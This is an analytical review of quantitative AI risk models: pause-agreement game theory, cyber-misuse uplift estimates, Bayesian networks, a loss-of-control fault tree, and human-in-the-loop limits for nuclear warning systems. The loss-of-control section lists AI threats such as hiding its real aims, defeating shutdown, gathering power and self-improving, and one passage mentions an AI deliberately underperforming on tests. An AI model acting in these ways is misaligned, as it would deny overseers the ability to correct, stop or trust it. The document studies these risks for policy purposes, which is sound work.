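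Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a similar result from a model of two rival powers that agree to pause AI development. For each country, a pause that both sides keep is worth 2.5, a secret breakout that the rival does not answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country that is caught in time returns to the race. So the gain from cheating is 0.7 and the penalty is 1.5, and the compliance condition gives

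0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32%

At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Monitoring that is just good enough to deter a calculating government therefore gives little protection against one that miscalculates or wants the breakout more than the model assumes.

Gan's 68% and Aarne and Petrie's 74% are close, but both depend on assumed payoffs, so neither confirms the other. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI. These values can also determine whether the agreement holds. In Gan's model, the countries would pay for at most a 49% chance of detection at the start of the pause. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 50% chance, and the agreement would fail.

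Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater could catch up with the leader. The time available to detect and answer a breakout falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring that initially gave a 32% chance of detection would then give only about 17%. The countries could pay for more monitoring, but after 18.9 months the cost of enough monitoring would exceed what they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they depend on judgements about how fast a rival could catch up.

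All these models are about secret cheating, but a state can also leave an agreement openly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that an open breakdown of the scenario's deal seems a bigger risk than a covert project. Better detection does little to prevent an open breakdown, because a government that leaves openly is not trying to hide it. In Gan's model, neither country would leave openly, because both prefer the pause to a race. A new government, a war or an unexpected technical advance could change that preference. An analyst would have to estimate the chance of each of these separately from the chance of cheating.

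## How do AI risk models estimate what people will do?

Models of arms control and AI agreements derive a government's choice from what the government stands to gain or lose. Models of the harm people could do with AI systems usually rely instead on experts' estimates of how many people would attack, how often they would try, and how much AI would help them.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, describes one of the most detailed methods. Its six steps lead from an AI system's test scores to an estimate such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

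### From a test score to a damage estimate

1. Analysts choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories that Murray and colleagues used for cybersecurity allow 560 combinations, so the analysts keep those that are plausible, that have happened before or that AI seems likely to affect.
2. They divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
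3. They estimate a baseline for each factor, meaning its value if attackers had no useful AI. Past incidents and statistics supply most of the evidence, and a specialist reviews the result.
4. They choose indicators of what an AI system can do. In practice these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The increase is called uplift.
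6. A computer combines the estimates into a range of possible damage.

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 50 × 20 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year.

In the sixth step, the analysts turn each expert's best guess and range into a curve. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that runs from 0 to 1. For quantities such as the number of groups they use a PERT distribution, a Beta curve stretched between a minimum and a maximum, with the mean

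(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

With a minimum of 10 groups, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 90, the mean is 30. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of results reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

The curves describe uncertainty about averages, so they leave out much of the variation between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the risk when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage.

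They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and did not check whether anyone would notice a wrong figure for the number of attackers.

### The human factors

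The number of attackers and the number of attempts depend on what people choose to do. Murray and colleagues tell their experts to consider that AI may speed up attacks and attract less skilled criminals. But the experts' main new evidence is a hacking puzzle that the AI can solve, which is little help in estimating how many people would turn to crime. That number also depends on the likely profit, the chance of arrest and other ways of making a living.

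No separate factor covers attackers who give up. Their decisions affect the number of attempts, but so do the failures of attackers who never manage to launch an attack. An average of five attempts a year could mean that every group tries five times, or that half the groups stop after one failure and the other half try nine times. Stopping every group's first attempt would make half the groups give up in the second case but might have little effect in the first.

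The probability of success can also include an implicit assumption about what the attacker chooses. Suppose an attacker can steal data over the internet, which works 50% of the time, or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, which works 30% of the time. If the attacker can try both, the chance of success is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 65%. If a failed attempt would expose the attacker, only one try is possible, and the chance is 50% for an attacker who knows which route is better and 40% for one who picks at random. Murray and colleagues distinguish in their models between attackers who can try both routes and those who can try only one, but an analyst still has to estimate which route attackers would choose.

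The simulation also omits a link between the number of attackers and their success rate. More people would probably attack if attacks succeeded more often, but Murray and colleagues do not measure how the two vary together. Suppose it is equally likely that 50 groups attack with a 2% success rate or that 150 groups attack with a 6% success rate. If each group makes 20 attempts and each success causes $1 million in damage, the total is $20 million in the first case and $180 million in the second, an average of $100 million. A simulation that draws the two factors separately gives an average of $80 million and puts the chance of the $180 million outcome at 25% instead of 50%.

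### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails.

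Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to estimate the uplift for one scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could solve every benchmark task. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more.

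The human experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage) than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can become at most 1.7 times as likely to succeed, but an expert can predict ten times as many attackers. The language models' estimates of probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities differed more and were often lower. So the language models' estimates are least well supported for the factors that depend most directly on people's choices.

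Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI can deceive people, which adds to the difficulty because several of the scenarios begin with deception. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and present them mainly so that other experts can dispute them.

### One step, two groups of experts

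In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to use a benchmark to estimate a probability. The pilot covered a single step, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company tries to create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. The experts then estimated the chance with help from an AI, assuming in turn that each of five Cybench tasks was the hardest the AI could do.

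The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of those could not attend, two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. Seven people's estimates remain for the first two tasks, but only five people's for the third and fourth. The experts worked in two groups, whose final answers for the first four tasks were:

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
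|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |

Overall, Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve all the tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

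Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware, and that few criminals knew how to use AI well. The groups therefore disagreed partly about criminals' abilities, and a higher AI score on the same puzzle benchmark would not settle the dispute.

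The discussions may have widened the gap. On the fourth task, one member of Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after hearing the others, while the two members of Group B ended on the same figure. With so few people, dividing them into groups differently might have changed the result.

### Linking the factors in a network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system has made cyberattacks unacceptably dangerous. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. Each variable has a set of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but theirs mostly follow the steps of one attack and leave out many possible links between variables.

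A network can represent a common cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that people find a way around an AI system's safeguards. If they do, there is a 60% chance that many criminals start using it and a 50% chance that a given attack succeeds. If they don't, both chances are 10%. The probability that many criminals use it and a given attack succeeds is

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 6.8%

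An analyst who worked out the two overall probabilities separately (20% and 18%) and multiplied them would get 3.6%, about half the correct figure.

Analysts can also update the network's probabilities in response to events. If investigators find that many criminals are using the system, the probability that its safeguards have failed rises from 20% to 60%, and the probability that a given attack succeeds rises from 18% to 34%.

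When data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a small set of observations. For example, an expert's estimate of a 20% success rate, given a weight of 10 cases, counts as two successes in 10 attempts. If investigators then record 12 successes in 30 real attempts, the combined estimate is 14 out of 40, or 35%.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network by checking whether it would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. In one 2025 incident, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Such cases directly inform estimates of the number of attempts per attacker, for which benchmarks provide little evidence. But an analyst also needs to know how many people had the same tool and did not use it for crime.

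Networks have drawbacks too. A variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The proposal uses phishing to illustrate the approach and does not set a definitive threshold.

### Using ranges instead of exact figures

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can give exact probabilities for unprecedented events. In their framework, PRA for AI, assessors place each likelihood in a broad band, typically covering an order of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate.

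The framework covers a much wider range of harms than the cyberattack models. Assessors review an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and the parts of society it could affect, then trace how harm could spread from one to another. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that this leaves less time for each scenario, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. For steps that depend on society's reaction, they expect assessors to rely mostly on structured judgement, supported by historical comparisons where possible.

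Murray and colleagues summarise the framework's calculation as the probability that a dangerous capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it, times the probability that the misuse causes harm. If each probability is between 1% and 10%, the product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range may accurately reflect what assessors know about misuse, but with a range that wide they cannot tell whether the system meets a regulator's limit of, for example, 1 in 100,000.

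### A 1 in 8 chance of losing control

The cyberattack models can start from past attacks. Murray and colleagues believe their method could also apply to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI, but they note that this risk has no baseline without AI.

A preprint posted in June 2026 nevertheless puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, or about 1 in 8, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It uses a fault tree with six threats. Each threat has a starting probability, and each leads to loss of control only if two or three barriers all fail. The preprint's central values give:

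| Threat | Starting probability | All barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI gathers power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real aims | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People turn AI into a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

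These add up to about 12.4%. The reported figure is slightly higher because some of the starting probabilities have ranges that extend further upwards than downwards.

Human choices affect the last threat, which depends on people who want to misuse AI, and several of the barriers. The preprint assigns failure rates of 45% to licensing, 55% to international agreements and 40% to limits on computing power. It takes its values from books, reports and surveys about AI risk, but many of these sources do not contain the numbers. For the 55% figure, the preprint states in its notes that no direct quotation supports the range, which it infers from general remarks about weak enforcement and the benefits of coordination.

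The narrow interval does not show that the risk is known to within a few percentage points. The simulation draws every value independently, so a high value for one barrier tends to cancel a low value for another. If all the inputs were high or low together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval from about 6% to 23%. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, changing only the starting probabilities moves the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, well beyond the published interval.

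The input ranges are also narrow. Most of the barriers' failure rates vary by only ten percentage points in either direction, while estimates of the overall risk in one expert survey that the preprint cites ranged from 10% to 80%. Splitting the threats into more independent parts would narrow the interval further, even with no new information about AI.

Independence is especially doubtful for government decisions. Limits on computing power appear as a barrier to three of the threats, and international agreements as a barrier to two. If governments refused to adopt such measures, the barriers would fail for all of those threats at once. With the other inputs at their average values, the fault tree gives:

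| International agreements and limits on computing power | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Fail at the preprint's average rates | 13% |
| Governments adopt neither | 28% |
| Governments adopt both, and both always work | 4.5% |

A policymaker would learn more from these three figures than from the 13% alone, because the policymaker has partial control over whether the second or third row applies. The inputs are still guesses, so the comparison illustrates how much the decision matters within the model and is not a forecast.

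The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that measures to limit the damage would mostly work. But the 1.85 is not evidence that the damage would be small, because the formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the preprint's central values give about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could occur together.

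### Choices by developers and governments

The cyberattack models mostly take the developer's decision as given. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they got around its safeguards or because its developer published the model for anyone to modify. They then calculate the added risk as if every attacker in the scenario made full use of those abilities. The pilot's questions likewise covered the chance of success given access, but not the chance of getting access.

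This is a reasonable starting point for a developer deciding whether to release a system without safeguards, since the estimate describes what could follow. The estimate overstates the harm if safeguards work or if many criminals do not adopt the system. Suppose that, in the pilot's step, an AI raises the chance of success from 25% to 60%, but only half the groups can use it. The average chance across all groups is then 42.5%.

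Developers also decide how thoroughly to test their systems. If they do not try hard enough to bring out an AI's abilities, or if the AI deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other parameter in a model that included it.

Decisions to pause or respond are harder to include because they may depend on the risk estimate itself. If a developer delays a release after seeing a high estimate, the predicted attacks may never happen, and the estimate would later look too high. A fairer test would record the forecast as conditional on release and score it only if the release went ahead, but most of the forecasts scored would then be low ones.

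An analyst could treat a pause as a branch in an event tree and estimate its probability from a model of the developer's or government's incentives, like the models used for AI agreements, but the cyberattack models do not do this.

### Forty-five correlations

At a workshop, 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed what AI risk models still lack. Jackson and colleagues' report on the workshop, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, notes that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so a model with five parameters has 10 pairs and one with ten has 45.

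An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with an average success rate of 50%. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Now suppose the AI is equally likely to be very capable, with 90% success at every step, or weak, with 10%. Each step still succeeds 50% of the time on average, but the whole attack succeeds about 30% of the time.

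Murray and colleagues avoid some of this error by asking for each estimate at a fixed level of AI capability, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The number of attackers, their attempts and the damage they do can still be correlated, because attackers differ in skill and motivation. Estimating all 45 correlations might not help, because each would be another uncertain number. The workshop report describes this as a strong argument for models with fewer parameters.

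Most of the models are also static. They describe one attack against fixed defences, although a real attack may last for weeks while each side reacts to the other. The workshop's participants discussed adding defenders' responses, or simulating individual attackers and defenders, but either would require many more assumptions about behaviour. The alternative is to update a simple model often, but the participants doubted there were enough people and money to do that.

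Models built from selected scenarios also tend to give a lower bound on total risk, because nine cyberattack scenarios cannot include every way of causing damage with AI. This matters less to someone comparing two defences than to someone who wants to show that a system is safe. The workshop report suggests building several models with different assumptions. If their estimates of total damage differ but the same defence helps most in every model, a decision-maker can still use the ranking of defences. A consistent ranking would be less reassuring if all the models contained the same mistaken assumption about attackers.

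Estimates are easiest to test for the technical steps. In an uplift study, researchers give an AI system to some people but not others, and compare how well they complete a task. This can show whether AI helps a novice break into a computer, but not how many novices would decide to become criminals.

Estimates of the number of attempts could be checked against records of real attacks. One of Murray and colleagues' models covers ransomware attacks in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them. It predicts that the number of these attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

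That prediction is useful because it could turn out to be wrong, but a rise would be hard to attribute to AI, since criminals' tools and companies' defences are changing at the same time. Incident databases often do not record whether an attacker used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, investigators will also have fewer attacks without AI for comparison.

### What the law requires

Developers already have to assess these risks, although there is no agreed method. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to model and estimate "systemic" risks from the most advanced AI models. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as noted in the workshop report, does not define the term.

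California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The workshop report describes catastrophic risks as those that could plausibly contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish their assessments and their plans for reducing the risk.

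The cyberattack models' estimates of yearly damage cannot be compared directly with SB 53's threshold of $1 billion from a single event. A model might predict $2 billion in yearly damage from thousands of attacks, none of which comes near $1 billion. To assess the law's threshold, a developer would need the probability of one very large attack, and Murray and colleagues think their method is likely to be inadequate for estimating it.

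Both the Code and SB 53 leave most details of the method open. For the same AI system, one developer might assume that 10 groups would try to use it for a major attack, and another might assume 1,000. If each group independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success in a year, the first developer would report a yearly risk of about 0.1% and the second about 10%.

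## Can a nuclear launch risk limit be met when a human is one of the safeguards?

Governments could also set a risk threshold, or maximum allowed risk, for the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry launch orders. So far, several nuclear-armed states have promised only to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must decide whether to launch. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that this promise is not enough if AI helps produce the warnings. They want each state to keep the risk of an accidental launch below a measurable limit, such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year, and to use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to check that its systems comply.

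Saltini and Pan take the regulation of nuclear power as their model. US regulators once mainly prescribed safety features, but by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also set a target for the outcome, which was that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. The NRC explains this approach with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, but who may use either a rip cord or an automatic device to open it. Saltini and Pan think such rules suit nuclear command because countries will use AI in different ways and the technology keeps changing.

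Their suggested limit is ten times stricter than the reactor target. It is also about 90,000 times lower than Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the yearly risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, although that estimate is very uncertain.

### An event tree for a false threat

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree that starts when an AI system "hallucinates" threat data, confidently reporting an attack that is not happening. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may catch the error by checking the early-warning system's source data. If both safeguards fail, the false data travel up the chain of command and become the basis for recommendations to strike. The analyst works out the probability that every safeguard fails, does the same for all other initiating events, and compares the total with the limit. If the total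 is too high, the state must remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

They give no probabilities for the branches. Suppose an AI system produces ten false threats a year and the automatic checks miss 1 in 1,000 of them, so that one reaches people every 100 years. To meet the limit, people may fail at most

(1 / 10,000,000) / (10 × 1 / 1,000) = 1 / 100,000

of the time. "People" here means everyone from the warning officers to the national leader. If the leader would launch on only 10% of the false threats that got past the officers, the officers could fail once in 10,000. But no test could establish that 10%, so a cautious assessor might give the leader no credit at all.

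This calculation also lets false threats from AI use up the whole limit. If they could use only a tenth of it, leaving room for ordinary sensor faults, unauthorised launches and other causes, people could fail only one time in a million.

### What it would take to show this

As with alarms that end without a launch, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the probability that people fail. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 100,000, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

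*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p* = 300,000

A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 474,000. The crews would also have to be much more reliable than the limit requires. Crews with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. For a 95% chance, their true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 6 million.

At ten trials a day and 250 working days a year, one crew would need 120 years to complete the test. A hundred crews could finish in just over a year, but operators who face ten false threats a day soon learn to expect them, whereas the real event would come once a century. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends testing operators in conditions close to real use, for example when they are tired, distracted or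 under pressure.

Unannounced trials would be more realistic, but an operator could mistake a drill for a real attack and act on it, as happened at Hawaii's agency. At the permitted failure rate, 300,000 trials would produce three failures on average. The organisers would have to cut the exercise off from live weapons without the operators noticing. They might also have to repeat much of the work after each major update to the AI, because the update could change the AI's errors and how convincing they look.

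Human reliability analysis offers little support for such a low figure. SPAR-H's base error rate for diagnosis, the task closest to deciding whether an attack is real, is 1 in 100. The NRC's 2005 list of good practices suggests that analysts should not put the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence below about 1 in 100,000, which is roughly the figure that people would have to achieve in this example. Below that level, it is hard to rule out rare events that the analysis omits, such as an operator's heart attack.

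Adding a second officer may not be enough, because the two officers' failures may not be independent. If each officer fails once in 1,000 times, then even with what THERP calls "low" dependence, both fail about once in 20,000 times, five times the limit of once in 100,000. To meet the limit, the second officer would have to catch 99% of the first officer's mistakes.

A state could instead rely more on the automatic checks, which a computer can test on millions of cases. The table shows ways to divide the work between the checks and the people, still assuming ten false threats a year.

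| Automatic checks miss | Failure-free tests of the checks | People may fail | Failure-free trials of the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1 in 100 | 300 |

The last two rows look achievable and are probably the best hope of meeting a numerical limit. But the test cases would have to resemble the false threats the AI will produce in a real crisis. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to provide enough training data for such systems. The same shortage affects tests. The table's figures also hold only if people are just as good at catching the false threats that the checks miss,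 which is unlikely.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice despite evidence that the system is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

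Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets changed their answer 14% of the time and the comparison group 23%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and suggest that military education helps, though they say they cannot prove this.

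These figures combine advice from AI and from human analysts. They are not error rates, because they count changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as the reverse. But the design allows a rough estimate of how often people switched answers when the advice contradicted them. There were two possible answers and about half the advice was wrong, so the advice should have contradicted the participant about half the time. If people switched only when contradicted, the cadets did so in about 28% of disagreements and the comparison group in about 46%.

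Skill may explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the comparison group managed 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answer. In the earlier experiment, too, participants who did well in practice were less likely to change their minds.

A missile warning officer has more training than a cadet, has minutes rather than seconds to decide, and can consult other sensors. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often such an officer would accept a false warning. However, it is 28,000 times the failure rate allowed in the example, so these advantages would have to reduce it by that factor. The experiment was also far too small to confirm a rate that low. The cadets received about 1,000 pieces of wrong advice, and resisting all of them would have shown only that their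 failure rate was below about 1 in 350.

Similar evidence comes from other fields. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also warns that people who must approve every decision tend to rubber-stamp them when there are many.

Military accidents show that people can trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to errors in an automated system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected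 the identification. Training officers to distrust an AI could therefore prevent accidents caused by overreliance but cause others in which officers reject correct information.

### Why the human check is not independent

False threats that get past the automatic checks are likely to be the most convincing, like the alarms that reached the leader in the earlier missile example.

Suppose people always recognise an ordinary false threat but accept a very convincing one half the time. Their overall failure rate would stay within 1 in 100,000 only if no more than 1 in 50,000 of the false threats that reached them were very convincing. At that limit, a representative set of 300,000 trials would contain only about six very convincing ones. If the designers had not thought of such cases, the trials would include none, and crews could pass every trial but still accept half of the very convincing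 false threats they met in real operation.

People may also rely on the same faulty information as the machine. In Saltini and Pan's tree, operators go back to the source data, but in practice an AI may already have filtered those data or combined them with others. An attacker who tampered with the sensors could deceive both the AI and the operators. *Nuclear security implications of AI and emerging technologies*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, reports on interviews with 32 experts. NTI's advisers had raised the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because new technologies can make the information people act on less reliable.

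Trust is a third link. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Greater trust could cancel the gain from a more accurate AI, as with the better sensor in the missile example.

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 shows that distrust of a warning system can be useful. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) writes that Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning partly because the system was new and relatively untested. An officer whose AI had given ten years of accurate warnings would not have that reason for doubt.

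Organisations can strengthen these links, because commanders who trust the AI may assign fewer people to check its warnings or allow less time for the check. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that human and organisational factors and safety culture are hard to assess with PRA. They therefore want states to keep defence in depth, layering safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together. A human check helps less in such a design if the person depends on the AI for information.

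They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They argue that the effort would still be worthwhile because it would reveal that promises of human control are inadequate. That conclusion follows if the lowest achievable risk is unacceptable, but not if the risk can't be estimated, because then nobody would know whether a system with a human in the loop is above or below the limit.

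### Replies and later versions

Later proposals focus more on testing than on any particular number. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), Saltini calls for thresholds for integrating AI and asks the European Union to fund research into which uses are most dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 memo recommends that US defence and nuclear agencies jointly develop a standard assessment of how often an AI gives false information in realistic conditions, how much operators depend on it, and how both respond to cyberattacks. The memo sets no limit on the risk of a launch.

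This approach requires much less evidence. A few hundred realistic trials could show that operators accept false threats 10% of the time with one display and 2% with another. That would be a good reason to choose the second display, though both rates are far too high to prove compliance with Saltini and Pan's limit.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers pay too much attention to AI in nuclear decisions. According to the article, leaders will not hand such a decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. As evidence, it cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which involved AI for nuclear decisions. But a secret project might not appear in published requests.

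The article's concerns are close to Saltini and Pan's. One is that AI will mislead people about what an enemy is doing. Another is that AI-guided hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a launch decision from the traditional 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Officers would then be less able to catch a false warning, even if the warning system used no AI.

A state could also meet the limit by changing its plans. If it would launch only after confirmed nuclear explosions on its territory, and never on a warning alone, it would depend much less on its officers' ability to recognise a false threat. Saltini and Pan's approach allows this because it sets the outcome and not the method. But Su and colleagues report that states with plans to launch on warning appear to be holding to them more firmly.

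### The case for a simple promise

A promise of human control has practical advantages over a numerical limit. A leader can explain such a promise in a sentence, and two rivals can agree on it without revealing how their warning systems work or how often they fail. It also rules out the most extreme design, a system that launches by itself, without requiring anyone to estimate that system's risk.

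In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover the production of warnings. The statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 was narrower. According to BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary echoed this. The full sequence of events in Saltini and Pan's event tree could occur without breaching the Biden-Xi statement, provided that a person who believed the false warning gave the order.

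After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Such a channel might help stop a false warning from leading to a launch, if officials could use it within the few minutes available.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the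 Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

The oral agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement, since it applies to all major military operations. But a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and an agreement known mainly from one official's interview is easy to reinterpret.

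The same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

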